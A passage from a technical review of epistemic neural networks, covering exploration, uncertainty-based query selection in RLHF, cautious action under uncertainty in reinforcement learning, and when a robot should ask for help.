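The first figure is good evidence that joint predictions matter, although it relies on only six kinds of network, each repeated with different seeds. The second is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the networks had almost the same marginal scores, which left little variation for performance to correlate with. A network with much worse marginal predictions would probably also have made worse choices.

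In both the testbed and the bandit, a random network of the same design generates the outcomes. The team therefore repeated the comparison on bsuite, a collection of small environments that do not come from random networks and that test separate skills such as exploration, memory and coping with noise. Bsuite is not a fully independent test, because two of the team, Osband and Benjamin Van Roy, had helped to design it. Better joint predictions were again associated with better performance, while the quality of marginal predictions showed no strong relation to it. The epinet did about as well as large ensembles with prior functions and used far less computation, even though its index had only two dimensions.

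The networks differed most on DeepSea, where only the epinet and the ensemble with prior functions consistently solved the large grids. Plain ensembles and dropout behaved almost like an ordinary network throughout bsuite, so having several hypotheses did not help when all of them implied that going right was not worthwhile.

The epinet coped less well than other methods when the size of the rewards changed. This is because, if known actions give rewards of around 100 and the prior network varies by about 1, hardly any index value will make the epinet predict that an unknown action is better. To reduce the problem, the team let the agent act at random for 100 steps and used those data to rescale the prior. This works only if the first 100 steps are typical of what comes later. None of the agents had a memory, so they improved between episodes through training, whereas an agent in the epistemic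 POMDP would remember earlier events.

### Optimism as an alternative

An agent can also explore by adding a bonus for uncertainty to its average estimate. For the corridor, the average value is 0.5 and the standard deviation across index values is 0.5. A bonus of one fifth of the standard deviation makes the corridor look as good as the detour, and with any larger bonus the robot tries the corridor on its first trip. The robot's choice then doesn't depend on which index value is drawn, but the designer has to choose the size of the bonus.

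Ma and Lee found that Thompson sampling had difficulty with large DeepSea grids even without a neural network. Their agents kept tables of what they had observed and updated their beliefs by exact formulas, so a poor neural approximation cannot explain the result. They suggest that drawing new hypotheses too often causes unnecessary exploration when the agent has nearly solved the task. Their own method replaces the estimated reward r with

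$$(1-P_U)\,r+P_U\,\mathcal E,\qquad P_U=\frac{\mathcal E}{\mathcal E_{\max}}$$

where 𝓔 is the epistemic uncertainty about a state and action. While the uncertainty is high, the agent mostly ignores its unreliable reward estimate and seeks information. As the uncertainty falls, the estimated reward takes over. In a small environment called Chain, this method earned 3,473 on average over 1,000 steps, compared with 3,158 for Thompson sampling.

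Ma and Lee also prove that their method can fail permanently if its prior is confidently wrong. In their example, an agent chooses between two actions, and its prior gives the better one a low value with little uncertainty. With high probability, the agent then keeps choosing the worse action indefinitely. An ENN with too small a prior scale could fail in the same way.

DEVOTE, the method that Diaz-Bone and colleagues developed from their work on random-wave priors and separate value networks, brings optimism to ENNs. Its exploring policy maximises

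$$\mathbb E_z\Big[b(s,a)+\beta\big(|c(s,a,z)+g(s,a,z)|+u(s,a,z)\big)\Big]$$

Here b is the expected value of the task's reward and g is the fixed prior. The network c learns to cancel g wherever the agent has data, so the absolute value of c + g is large only for unfamiliar actions. The network u estimates how much more novelty the agent could reach after an action. A second policy, trained only on b, learns to do the task as well as possible using the data the agent already has.

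In three environments without rewards, Diaz-Bone and colleagues measured how much of each environment an agent visited. DEVOTE reached the most of a spiral maze and did best with a simulated running robot, and it matched the best alternative on DeepSea. Thompson sampling with an ensemble and ordinary prior functions did well in the maze but helped little in the other two. The test favours DEVOTE, because Thompson sampling selects actions for their predicted reward and so gives the agent no reason to visit a place once every hypothesis predicts nothing valuable there. But DEVOTE also collected the most reward in two tasks with rewards, where the agent had to get past an easy but inferior solution. One involved an ant-like robot behind a wall, and the other a robot arm moving an object to a target.

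Exploration also needs a network that can keep learning, because each discovery lowers the bonus in one place and makes another region the most interesting. In a U-shaped maze, a growing share of the network's units became almost inactive during training, and exploration stalled. Diaz-Bone and colleagues prevented this by regularly mixing new random weights into the exploring policy and into u, but not into the network for the task's reward.

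### Choosing which questions to ask people

Much of the recent work on exploration with ENNs concerns language models. Developers commonly tune such a model by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. The language model then trains to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If r₁ and r₂ are the scores of two answers, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

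$$p=\frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}}$$

Each choice takes a person's time, so it matters which pairs people see. As with the corridor, the useful pairs are those on which the hypotheses disagree, not those for which every hypothesis gives p = 0.5.

Osband and colleagues took the first step towards this use of ENNs in 2022, when they added an epinet to BERT, a language model with about 100 million weights. At each training step, the program scored 40 unlabelled examples for uncertainty and requested labels for the four with the highest scores. On the classification tasks of GLUE, a standard set of language tests, it matched ordinary training with half as many labels on average. Choosing examples by the entropy of the average prediction worked less well, since it favoured ambiguous examples. An epinet trained on random examples also did much worse, so the gain came from the selection and not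 just the larger network. Ensembles and dropout saved labels too, but needed more computation. In the later study by Kubík and colleagues, entropy did about as well as mutual information, which suggests that the advantage of an epistemic score varies between tasks.

Thompson sampling offers a different way to choose. *Shattering the Agent-Environment Interface for Fine-Tuning Inclusive Language Models* (2023) describes an agent that keeps an ensemble of language models and, for each prompt, draws one of them to write both answers. Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, instead used an ensemble for the reward model. A small language model, Gemini Nano, wrote 100 answers to each prompt, and ten small networks scored them. The team compared four ways to choose a pair:

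- Passive exploration picks two answers at random.
- Boltzmann exploration favours answers with high predicted rewards and uses no uncertainty estimate.
- Infomax picks the pair whose predicted choice varies most across the ten networks.
- Double Thompson sampling draws two networks and takes the favourite answer of each, drawing again if they agree.

Double Thompson sampling did best. It needed only about a tenth as many choices to reach the level that passive exploration reached after 30,000. Infomax learned quickly at first but later fell far behind, perhaps because it kept collecting feedback on answers that earlier feedback had already shown were probably poor. The ensemble's marginal predictions were about as good as a single network's, but its joint predictions were much better.

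A larger model simulated the human choices. When asked the same question twice, it gave the same answer only about 62% of the time on average, about what one would expect if it chose one answer over the other three times out of four. With labels this random, an agent that mistakes ambiguity for its own ignorance will waste many questions. The language model itself did not learn in this experiment. After training, the program used the reward model to pick the best of 100 answers.

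### A tenfold saving in feedback

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained the language model as well. They used a 9-billion-weight version of Gemma and 200,000 prompts on subjects such as writing, coding and mathematics. Their ENN is an ensemble with prior functions, not an epinet. It adds 100 pairs of small networks to the reward model, which increases the number of weights by less than 5%. Each pair has a fixed prior network and a trained one.

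For each prompt, the language model writes 16 answers. Each of the 100 ensemble members predicts the choice between the two answers in every possible pair, and the program requests a choice between the two answers whose predictions have the highest variance. One prompt asked whether a comment about water-rich foods was positive or negative. The pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. The pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral.", so a choice between them shows which judgement people consider correct.

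With fewer than 20,000 choices, this method matched the performance that standard offline training reached with 200,000. The ENN accounts for only part of the saving, because the method also updates the language model as choices arrive. Asghari and colleagues compared four methods, which differ as follows:

| Method | Which model writes the answers | Which pair people see |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | The original model | Random |
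| Periodic | A model retrained every 25,600 choices | Random |
| Online | A model updated every 64 choices | Random |
| Information-directed | A model updated every 64 choices | The pair with the highest variance |

Only the last two rows isolate the benefit of choosing questions with an ENN. Online learning did much better than offline learning even with random pairs, because the questions were about answers the improving model would currently give. Earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant to every training signal.

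Choosing pairs by variance brought a further large gain. *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, a newsletter review from The Weekly Salt, points out that neither periodic nor plain online training matched the full method. The tenfold figure compares the full method with offline training, so the ENN does not account for all of it.

The selection rule is essentially infomax, which had lost to double Thompson sampling in 2024. It may do better here because an improving language model writes fewer poor answers for the rule to waste questions on. This remains a guess, because the four-way comparison did not include double Thompson sampling. It also omitted an epinet and a plain ensemble, either of which might have done as well.

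As in 2024, the experiment used simulated human choices. They came from a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. The same reward model judged the final models, so a method that learned its quirks faster would score better, even if real people did not share those quirks.

The paper also projects a 1,000-fold saving, with a million choices matching a billion offline ones. This is an extrapolation from curves fitted to the results. If n is the number of choices, each curve has the form

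$$w(n)=1-0.5\,(n/a)^{-b}$$

where w is the share of comparisons that the trained model wins against the original, and a and b are constants fitted for each method. The projection extends the offline curve to 5,000 times the largest amount of data in the experiment. Going from a tenfold to a thousandfold saving also implies that each doubling of well-chosen data is worth about 4.5 times as much offline data, over the whole of that range. The measured tenfold saving is strong evidence for the simulated setting, but the thousandfold one is speculative.

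### Exploring after the environment changes

Thompson sampling tends to stop exploring as the hypotheses come to agree. If the delivery robot finds the corridor blocked, the network soon predicts a blocked corridor for every index value. The robot then keeps taking the detour, which provides no evidence about the corridor, so it will not notice when someone clears the blockage. An agent in a changing environment therefore needs a way to become uncertain again.

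Akgül, Baykal and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Non-stationary Dynamics with Evidential Proximal Policy Optimization*, tested one approach on simulated walking robots. Their method is not an ENN, since it has no index. For each state, an evidential network outputs the parameters of a distribution over the mean and variance of the value. Three of them, α, β and ν, determine the uncertainty:

$$\mathrm{Var}[V]=\underbrace{\frac{\beta}{\alpha-1}}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{\frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha-1)}}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

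The method estimates how much better an action is than the policy's usual behaviour, then adds a bonus proportional to the standard deviation. The bonus uses the total variance, including the aleatoric part, so it can also lead the robot to choose actions whose results are merely noisy.

In one set of tests, the floor's friction changed every 500,000 steps. In the other, some of the robot's joints gradually lost strength and then recovered it. The table gives the average reward per episode throughout training, over 15 repetitions. PPO is the standard algorithm the method builds on, and PFO is a variant of PPO meant to keep networks adaptable. The two versions of the bonus differ in how heavily they weight uncertainty about the current state.

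| Method | Changing friction | Weakened joints |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,406 | 2,133 |
| PFO | 2,279 | 2,184 |
| Evidential network, no bonus | 2,658 | 2,643 |
| Evidential network, first bonus | 2,962 | 2,781 |
| Evidential network, second bonus | 2,908 | 2,828 |

When friction changed, the bonus added about as much as the evidential network did on its own. When joints weakened, most of the improvement came from the network, and the bonus added 5% to 7%. In one test on a four-legged robot, however, the bonus lowered the average from 2,203 to about 2,100.

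Akgül and colleagues attribute the gains to uncertainty rising after a change, which keeps the network learning and directs exploration. This explanation is plausible but untested, because they did not check whether the uncertainty estimates were accurate. The pace of adaptation also matters, since a real robot making 20 decisions a second would need almost seven hours for the 500,000 steps between two changes in friction.

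The robot would also start exploring again if its hypotheses included corridors that can change. If a blocked corridor has some chance of reopening each day, the robot grows less certain that it is still blocked the longer it stays away, and after enough time it will try the corridor again.

### When exploring in use is acceptable

The earlier comparison between a harmless blocked corridor and one that traps the robot extends to any amount of damage and any number of trips. Suppose that one attempt tells the robot for good whether the corridor is open. If n trips remain, an open corridor gains the robot 0.4 on each of them. A blocked one loses the 0.6 it would have earned from the detour, plus any damage D. Trying the corridor pays if the probability that it is open exceeds

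$$\frac{0.6+D}{0.4\,n+0.6+D}$$

| Damage if the corridor is blocked | 1 trip left | 10 trips left | 100 trips left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 13% | 1.5% |
| 10 | 96% | 73% | 21% |
| 100 | 99.6% | 96% | 72% |

If a blocked corridor does no damage and many trips remain, the robot should try even an unlikely shortcut once. It should be fairly sure the corridor is open before entering if the damage would equal the value of 100 perfect trips.

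Thompson sampling ignores both the damage and the remaining time. When the robot samples the hypothesis that the corridor is open, it enters, however bad the result would be if the corridor were blocked. If the robot gives "open" a probability of 1% and the corridor is blocked, it still has a 63% chance of entering at least once in 100 trips. Optimism has the same weakness if the bonus is large enough to outweigh the expected damage.

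Asking a paid rater to compare two answers is close to the ideal case for exploration, because a poor question wastes only a little time and nobody has to act on the worse answer. Exploration is riskier when the answers go to people who need them. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024), which also applies Thompson sampling to preference learning, treats feedback from online users as a separate setting, in which the quality of the answers matters while the agent is still learning. A chatbot might reasonably offer a user two drafts of a letter, but it should not test an uncertain answer about the dose of a medicine.

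In other cases the agent can explore before deployment, or only within limits. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) trains a controller for an electricity network with an optimistic bonus for epistemic uncertainty. During training, the controller chooses only actions that satisfy the network's operating constraints, and the bonus has less influence as training goes on. This is sensible when someone can list the safe actions in advance. Otherwise, the uncertainty estimate can be used to steer the agent away from uncertain actions, as *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* does with an epinet.

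## Acting more cautiously as uncertainty rises

To explore, an agent can add a bonus for uncertainty to its estimate of each action's value. To avoid costly mistakes, it can subtract a penalty instead. With an ENN, it calculates the value of every action under many index values z and chooses the action with the highest score:

$$\text{score}(a)=\text{mean}_z\,Q(s,a,z)-k\cdot\text{spread}_z\,Q(s,a,z)$$

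The spread is the standard deviation across index values, and k sets how cautious the agent is. Suppose a robot can take a shortcut with a mean value of 10 and a spread of 4, or a main route with a mean of 8 and a spread of 1.

| k | Shortcut | Main route | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 | Shortcut |
| 0.5 | 8 | 7.5 | Shortcut |
| 2/3 | 7.33 | 7.33 | Either |
| 1 | 6 | 7 | Main route |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | Main route |

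The scores are equal when 10 − 4k = 8 − k, so the robot switches to the main route once k exceeds 2/3. It keeps working on either route. If k is 1 and the shortcut's spread later falls below 3, the robot goes back to the shortcut.

Spread affects the choice only when it differs between actions. If an unfamiliar building raised both spreads to 4, the scores would be 10 − 4k and 8 − 4k, and the robot would take the shortcut however large k was. For the rule to work in unfamiliar surroundings, the robot needs some action whose result stays fairly predictable there, such as driving slowly.

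*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the bonus as standard when an agent can collect new data and the penalty as standard when it has only logged data. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the penalty to choose actions during training, so that fewer errors pass from one value estimate to the next. Its method has only two value networks, so the mean minus one standard deviation is the lower of the two estimates.

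If the penalty is proportional to the spread, a large enough expected gain can outweigh any amount of uncertainty. *Bridging Active Exploration and Uncertainty-Aware Deployment Using Probabilistic Ensemble Neural Network Dynamics* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2023) tested this in an off-road driving simulator. An ensemble of five networks predicted how the car would move. In training, the car sought out manoeuvres on which the networks disagreed. In deployment it no longer learned, so it avoided both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty.

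With no penalty for uncertainty, the car drove over large bumps and overturned. With a penalty proportional to uncertainty, it chose gentler ground in two places but still drove over the largest bump. Wherever uncertainty passed a threshold, a third version added a penalty as large as the one for hitting the track boundary. That car slowed down and took a detour. The peak roll rate was 2.46 radians per second with no penalty, 2.06 with the proportional penalty and 1.56 with the threshold penalty added.

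### The worst case among plausible values

The simple rule scores each action separately. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* treats the values of all the actions together, much as a joint prediction covers several labels together. Its method, ERSAC, extends SAC-N, an offline method that trains N value networks and gives each action the lowest value that any of them predicts.

Suppose a robot knows that exactly one of two corridors is open, but not which. It can also take a detour worth 0.4.

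| | Left corridor | Right corridor | Detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the left one is open | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| If the right one is open | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Worst case in SAC-N | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

SAC-N takes the worst value from each column, as if both corridors could be blocked at once, so the robot takes the detour. Picking a corridor at random would be better, earning the robot 0.5 on average under either hypothesis. ERSAC can find this policy if its set of plausible values contains only the hypotheses and their weighted averages (their convex hull).

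ERSAC's main version uses an ellipsoid instead. If π lists the probabilities with which a policy chooses each action, the policy's worst-case value is

$$\pi^{\top}\mu-\Upsilon\sqrt{\pi^{\top}\Sigma\,\pi}$$

where μ contains the mean values, Σ their variances and covariances, and Υ sets the size of the ellipsoid. For a policy that always takes the same action, this is the simple rule with k = Υ. For a mixture, the covariances matter too. With Υ = 1, always taking the main route has a worst-case value of 7. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, taking the shortcut on a fifth of trips raises this to 7.27. If the two estimates rise and fall together exactly, the same mixture lowers it to 6.8.

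An epinet can supply the ellipsoid directly. For each action a, it outputs a vector v_a, and the action's value under index z is

$$Q(s,a,z)=\mu_a+v_a^{\top}z$$

Because z is Gaussian, the covariance between actions a and b is v_aᵀv_b, which the program can compute without sampling index values. This works only if the output is linear in z, which the standard epinet's output is not.

The designer chooses how much of the Gaussian's probability the ellipsoid contains. ERSAC's experiments use 90%, which makes Υ about 2.1 with two actions and 2.8 with four. The same percentage therefore makes an agent more cautious about each action when it has more actions.

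The policy learns to maximise the worst case, which also forms part of the target for the value estimates, so penalties build up over a long task. Without some form of regularisation, training could also shrink the ellipsoid to a point. The epinet's fixed prior helps to prevent this.

In a simulated spacecraft landing, ERSAC did best relative to SAC-N when the log was short. A score of 0 matches a random policy, and 100 matches a good reference policy.

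| Steps in the log | SAC-N | Convex hull from an ensemble | Ellipsoid from an ensemble | Ellipsoid from an epinet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 69 | 74 | 97 | 97 |
| 10,000 | 93 | 99 | 101 | 102 |
| 100,000 | 98 | 100 | 104 | 106 |
| Seconds per training epoch | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.10 |

The ensemble and the epinet score about the same when both use an ellipsoid, so the gain comes from the shape of the set. The epinet makes the method faster. On a pole-balancing task, the differences were small even with the shortest log (76 for SAC-N and 77 for the epinet version).

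The epinet version scored higher than SAC-N on all five Atari games. It had the best score of any method in two of them, but led by only two points, with a standard deviation of five across three runs. All of these tests used the environment that had produced the log, so they don't show whether the ellipsoid would grow in a changed environment. Epinets' weak detection results on unfamiliar images leave that in doubt.

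### Planning for the worst until data arrive

Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Act as You Learn*, studied an agent that receives a notice that its environment has changed, but not how. Their algorithm, ADA-MCTS, plans by Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates thousands of possible action sequences and concentrates on the promising ones. Each simulated step needs a next state, and the algorithm has two ways to choose it:

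- If the agent knows the new environment well enough at that point, it draws the next state from its model of the new environment.
- Otherwise, it assumes the worst next state that its model of the old environment allows.

The agent counts as knowing enough about a state and action when the new model's epistemic variance for them is no more than 0.02 above the old model's, and its average aleatoric variance is no higher than before. The epistemic condition applies to each state and action separately, so the agent can plan normally in one place and cautiously in another. The aleatoric condition may keep the agent cautious however much it learns if the environment has permanently become more random.

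The variances come from a Bayesian neural network, not an epinet. The network starts from the old model's weights and retrains as new data come in.

Luo and colleagues used three small grid worlds: a frozen lake with holes, a path beside a cliff, and a narrow bridge between holes. At first the agent moved in its intended direction 70% of the time. They then changed this probability to values between 40% and 100%. They compared ADA-MCTS with ordinary tree search and with RATS, an earlier method that always plans for the worst case. The table gives the average discounted reward.

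| Environment and share of moves that work | Ordinary search, old model | RATS, old model | RATS, true new dynamics | ADA-MCTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff, 40% | −0.52 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| Cliff, 100% | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Lake, 40% | −0.89 | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Lake, 100% | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Bridge, 40% | −0.71 | −0.68 | −0.66 | −0.64 |
| Bridge, 100% | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.18 |

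When the cliff path and the lake became more slippery, caution helped a great deal. ADA-MCTS scored higher than RATS in 16 of the 18 settings even when RATS was given the true new dynamics, although several of these leads were within the margin of error and RATS could search only three steps ahead. ADA-MCTS was also faster, taking 4 to 7 seconds per decision while RATS took 20 to 25, but that is still far too slow for a moving car.

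When every move worked, ordinary search with the outdated model did better than ADA-MCTS in all three environments. The change had made the old plan safer, so caution only reduced the reward. On the lake, RATS with the old model scored exactly zero, meaning it neither fell in nor reached the goal. An agent told only that something has changed can't tell whether the change is for the better, so the value of caution depends on how often changes make things worse.

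A later comparison was less favourable to ADA-MCTS. *NS-Gym* (Keplinger, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a toolkit for environments that change and compared six algorithms. Its team included all four of the original researchers. After a single change in the same three kinds of grid world, ADA-MCTS had the best score in only one of nine settings, the most slippery lake, where it scored 0.67 and RATS scored 0.60. On the least slippery lake, it scored 0.49 and RATS scored 0.97. On the most slippery cliff path, its average return was −1,503, compared with −478 for the best method.

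The agents in that comparison received no notice of the change. ADA-MCTS assumes that the agent is notified, so the results may understate what it can do. In practice, though, something has to detect the change before the method can respond to it.

### Safety margins that follow the uncertainty

Caution can also vary gradually. *Quantifying Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* (Ganguly and Křetínský, 2026) proposes the RATTL method for an agent that assigns probabilities to several types of environment. The agent plans for the worst model within a certain distance of its average prediction. This distance is proportional to the entropy of the agent's beliefs, so the set of models shrinks as the agent becomes surer of its environment.

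In one example, an agent crosses a bridge that may be good or bad. It gains 100 points for reaching the far side and loses 1,000 for falling. Crawling takes away 20 points and always works, while sprinting takes away 1 but makes the agent fall if the bridge is bad. The agent crawls until it is 98.3% sure that the bridge is good, then sprints.

This example supports the method less than it seems to, because an agent that only maximised its average reward would switch at the same point. If p is the probability that the bridge is good, sprinting gives an average reward of 1,100p − 1,001 and crawling gives 80, so sprinting is better when p exceeds 0.983. RATTL's penalty is the same for both actions near this point, so it cancels out, as the equal spreads of the shortcut and the main route did.

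The set also includes models in which crawling leads to a fall, although crawling is safe on both types of bridge. At 85% confidence, RATTL assigns crawling a value of −385. A convex hull of the agent's two hypotheses would give crawling the correct value of 80.

*Breaking the Epistemic Trap* (Banerjee and Goan, 2026) proposes tightening safety margins when uncertainty about the state and uncertainty about the dynamics become hard to separate. Suppose a wheeled robot has a loose wheel and drifts off course. It is hard for the robot to tell whether its position estimate is wrong or its wheels no longer respond as expected. It needs to know its position to find out which wheel is loose, but it needs to know how its wheels behave to work out its position.

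They measure this coupling with κ, the mutual information between the state s and the dynamics θ. The value of κ selects one of three modes. The thresholds here come from their tests on a simulated two-legged walker.

| κ | Main aim | Behaviour of the robot with the loose wheel |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | Do the task | Drives to its goal as usual |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | Do the task and learn | Drives carefully and makes occasional checks |
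| Above 0.5 | Find the fault | Stops heading for the goal and makes test movements |

As κ rises, the robot accepts less expected risk and places more weight on gaining information about its dynamics. These two adjustments can conflict because a test movement may be risky. Banerjee and Goan do not specify how quickly the risk limit should tighten.

The experiments removed some of the walker's sensor readings, changed how it moved (by delaying its actions or making its body heavier, for example), or did both at once. In one case, the sensor fault alone reduced performance by 19% and the movement change alone reduced it by 27%, but together they reduced it by 77%, well above the 46% sum. The combined loss exceeded the sum of the separate losses by more than 5% of normal performance in only about 13% of the 120 configurations. This share was 23% among configurations with delayed actions and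 9% among those without.

The tests of κ itself are weaker. Exact mutual information is too hard to compute, so Banerjee and Goan use the sum of two scores instead. One is the prediction error of a five-network ensemble, compared with its normal level. The other depends on the share of sensors that are missing and the length of the delay. The sum can be large even when the two uncertainties are unrelated. The experimenters also knew the share of missing sensors and the delay, which a deployed robot would have to discover.

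The average κ was 0.036 in normal conditions, 0.089 with missing sensors, 0.332 with delayed actions and 0.496 with both. The formula for κ adds 0.3 for a one-step delay, so the ensemble contributed only about 0.03 in the delayed case, no more than in normal conditions. It contributed more with both faults, at least 0.08, but the average κ was still just below the threshold for the most cautious mode, even though the walker fell.

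The experiments tested only the uncertainty signal, so nobody yet knows whether switching modes would have kept the walker upright. The ensemble also stays frozen after training, so it cannot learn from the test movements. The paper suggests adding a second ensemble that keeps learning.

### When caution prevents learning

With k = 1, the robot always takes the main route, so the shortcut's spread stays at 4. If the shortcut is really worth 10, the robot loses 2 on every trip.

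The same thing can happen before training starts. In a test problem from *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, an operator decides when to replace a machine that wears out over ten stages. A cautious operator replaces it at stage 6 and a bold one at stage 9. The cautious operator's log contains little information about badly worn machines, however long it gets. An agent that trains on this log and avoids uncertain actions will inherit the operator's caution without any evidence that it was necessary.

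Ganguly and Křetínský prove that their agent's caution fades and its value approaches the best possible one, but only if the agent keeps visiting situations that distinguish the types of environment. This condition can fail in their bridge example, because crawling has the same result on a good bridge and a bad one. An agent that starts out 50% sure the bridge is good will therefore crawl every time and never become more certain.

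Good joint predictions offer one solution, because taking a safe action can also reduce uncertainty about a risky one. Suppose the robot's estimates for the two routes follow a joint Gaussian distribution with a correlation of 0.9, perhaps because both depend on how slippery the building's floors are. Suppose also that enough trips establish that the main route is worth exactly 8. The spread for the shortcut then falls from 4 to 1.74 without the robot trying it, and its score at k = 1 rises to 8.26, so the robot switches to the shortcut. If the estimates were independent, the shortcut's score would stay at 6. However, the robot will be overconfident if its ENN has learned a correlation that does not exist.

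An agent can also reduce its caution on a schedule. *Evolving Robustness-Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (Song, Wang and Zhou, 2026) scores each action by a chosen percentile of its plausible values. For Gaussian values, a percentile below the 50th works like a positive k, and one above it works like an exploration bonus. The robot's choice between its two routes switches at about the 25th percentile. The algorithm starts with a low percentile and raises it as data accumulate, especially for actions the agent has rarely tried.

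They prove that total regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, so the average regret per step goes to zero. The guarantee covers long-run reward and doesn't rule out a disastrous attempt along the way. Song and colleagues address the risk of acting on poor estimates and leave inherently dangerous actions to research on safe exploration.

An agent can also favour uncertain branches while searching in simulation, then choose its real action cautiously. Planners that did this performed better in *A Bayesian Approach to Online Planning* (2024). This approach helps an agent make better use of what it already knows, but it does not replace missing data. The gains also depended on good uncertainty estimates. The planners beat ordinary search when given the true uncertainty, even with errors of up to 20%, but a trained network's estimates were not accurate enough to help.

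Sometimes no available action is safe. On the bridge in *Act as You Learn*, when only 40% of moves worked, every method scored between −0.71 and −0.64, including the two that had access to the true dynamics. Caution and knowledge of the dynamics helped little because the agent was likely to fall whatever it did. The most cautious car that Kim and colleagues tested also drove over one bump it could not avoid.

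When every available action is bad, a penalty for uncertainty can at best help select the least bad one. The timing of the warning then matters more than the size of the penalty. A delivery robot whose uncertainty rises at the entrance to a flooded corridor can still turn back or call a supervisor, but halfway along it may be unable to do either.

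## Asking for help or handing over

A robot can decide when to call a supervisor by computing an uncertainty score at every step and comparing it with a threshold. If the score exceeds the threshold, the robot stops and waits, asks a question, or hands control to a person or another program.

Designers usually set the threshold on familiar data held out from training. With an ENN, they could run the robot in familiar buildings, record the mutual information across index values at each step, and use the 95th percentile as the threshold. The robot then raises a false alarm on about 5% of familiar steps. The rate of correct alarms depends on how much the score rises in unfamiliar places, which designers can't measure with familiar data.

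A robot that makes 20 decisions a second with a false-alarm rate of 5% raises one false alarm per second on average. It can reduce false alarms by averaging the score over several steps, or by stopping only after several high scores in a row. Requiring two in a row would cut the rate to 0.25% if false alarms were independent, but successive camera images are nearly identical, so false alarms tend to come in runs. Both methods also delay correct alarms.

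Another option is to test for a change in the score over time. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) uses a sequential test, which limits the chance of a false alarm over a whole run, not just at each step. Its monitor checks whether a robot is leaving a safe region but does not estimate epistemic uncertainty. When the monitor on a robot arm raises an alarm, the motion command drops to zero and brakes lock the joints. The arm is then safe but cannot finish its task without help or a better policy.

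### When asking is worth the cost

Suppose the agent will fail with probability p if it continues alone, and a helper would fail with probability h. A failure loses L, and asking costs c. Continuing loses pL on average and asking loses hL + c, so the agent should ask when

$$(p-h)\,L>c$$

If a failure carries a loss of 100, asking for help carries a loss of 5, and the helper fails 2% of the time, asking has the lower expected loss when the agent's own failure risk is above 7%. The table gives this break-even risk for other helper failure rates and losses from asking, with the loss from failure still at 100.

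| Cost of asking | Helper fails 2% of the time | Helper fails 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 21% |
| 5 | 7% | 25% |
| 20 | 22% | 40% |

The designer needs records of past failures to find the uncertainty score that corresponds to a 7% chance of failure, because the score is not itself a failure probability. A score that only ranks situations correctly by risk can still be useful. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* reports tests of 15 language models on multiple-choice questions. The probabilities from chat-tuned models did not match the models' accuracy, but answers with higher probabilities were more likely to be correct.

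The rule also shows why an agent shouldn't always ask where it is most uncertain. If a corridor is so flooded that the robot and its supervisor would each fail 90% of the time, asking wastes 5. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) contrasts Chow's rule, which assumes a fixed penalty for declining to answer, with learning to defer, which takes the helper's performance into account. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) includes a simple version of the second approach. The robot asks when the progress it predicts on its own is below 0.2 and the predicted outcome of an intervention is above 0.2. The paper's main method instead learns to maximise the total reward over the task.

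The longer an agent waits to ask for help, the less a helper may be able to do. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* notes that handing over is most valuable before the agent commits itself, and may become less valuable as side effects build up. *RESCUE* (2026) measures this for robots. It saves the robot's state at intervals during a run, then returns to each saved state and tries the available interventions. For each one, it estimates the chance of completing the task in the remaining time and the burden of delays, resets and retries. By this measure, an alarm that correctly predicts a failure is useless if no intervention can still prevent that failure.

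Waiting also has a benefit, because the agent learns more about whether it needs help. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) therefore treats the decision as an optimal-stopping problem. At each step, a language-model agent either hands the task to a stronger model or continues and observes more, based on a running estimate of whether its own work will be correct.

### Why most alarms can be false

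Suppose 1% of a robot's steps are unfamiliar, and its detector raises an alarm on 90% of these steps and on 5% of familiar ones. Over 10,000 steps, the result is:

| Type of step | Number | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 100 | 90 |
| Familiar | 9,900 | 495 |
| Total | 10,000 | 585 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms, or about 15%, are correct. At the same detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.9% for half of the alarms to be correct.

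The detector in this example is also better than the ones tested on images. The epinet in Ray's experiments had an average AUROC of 0.875. If the scores of familiar and unfamiliar steps followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with this AUROC would catch about 49% of unfamiliar steps at a false-alarm rate of 5%, and about 9% of its alarms would be correct.

A mostly wrong alarm can still be worth acting on if unfamiliar steps are dangerous enough. Suppose the robot fails on 40% of unfamiliar steps and 1% of familiar ones, whether or not the detector raises an alarm. Its average failure risk at an alarm is then

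$$\frac{90\times0.4+495\times0.01}{585}=0.07$$

This equals the break-even risk given earlier. If the robot fails on more than 40% of unfamiliar steps, asking for help at every alarm is worthwhile on average, even though about 85% of the alarms are false.

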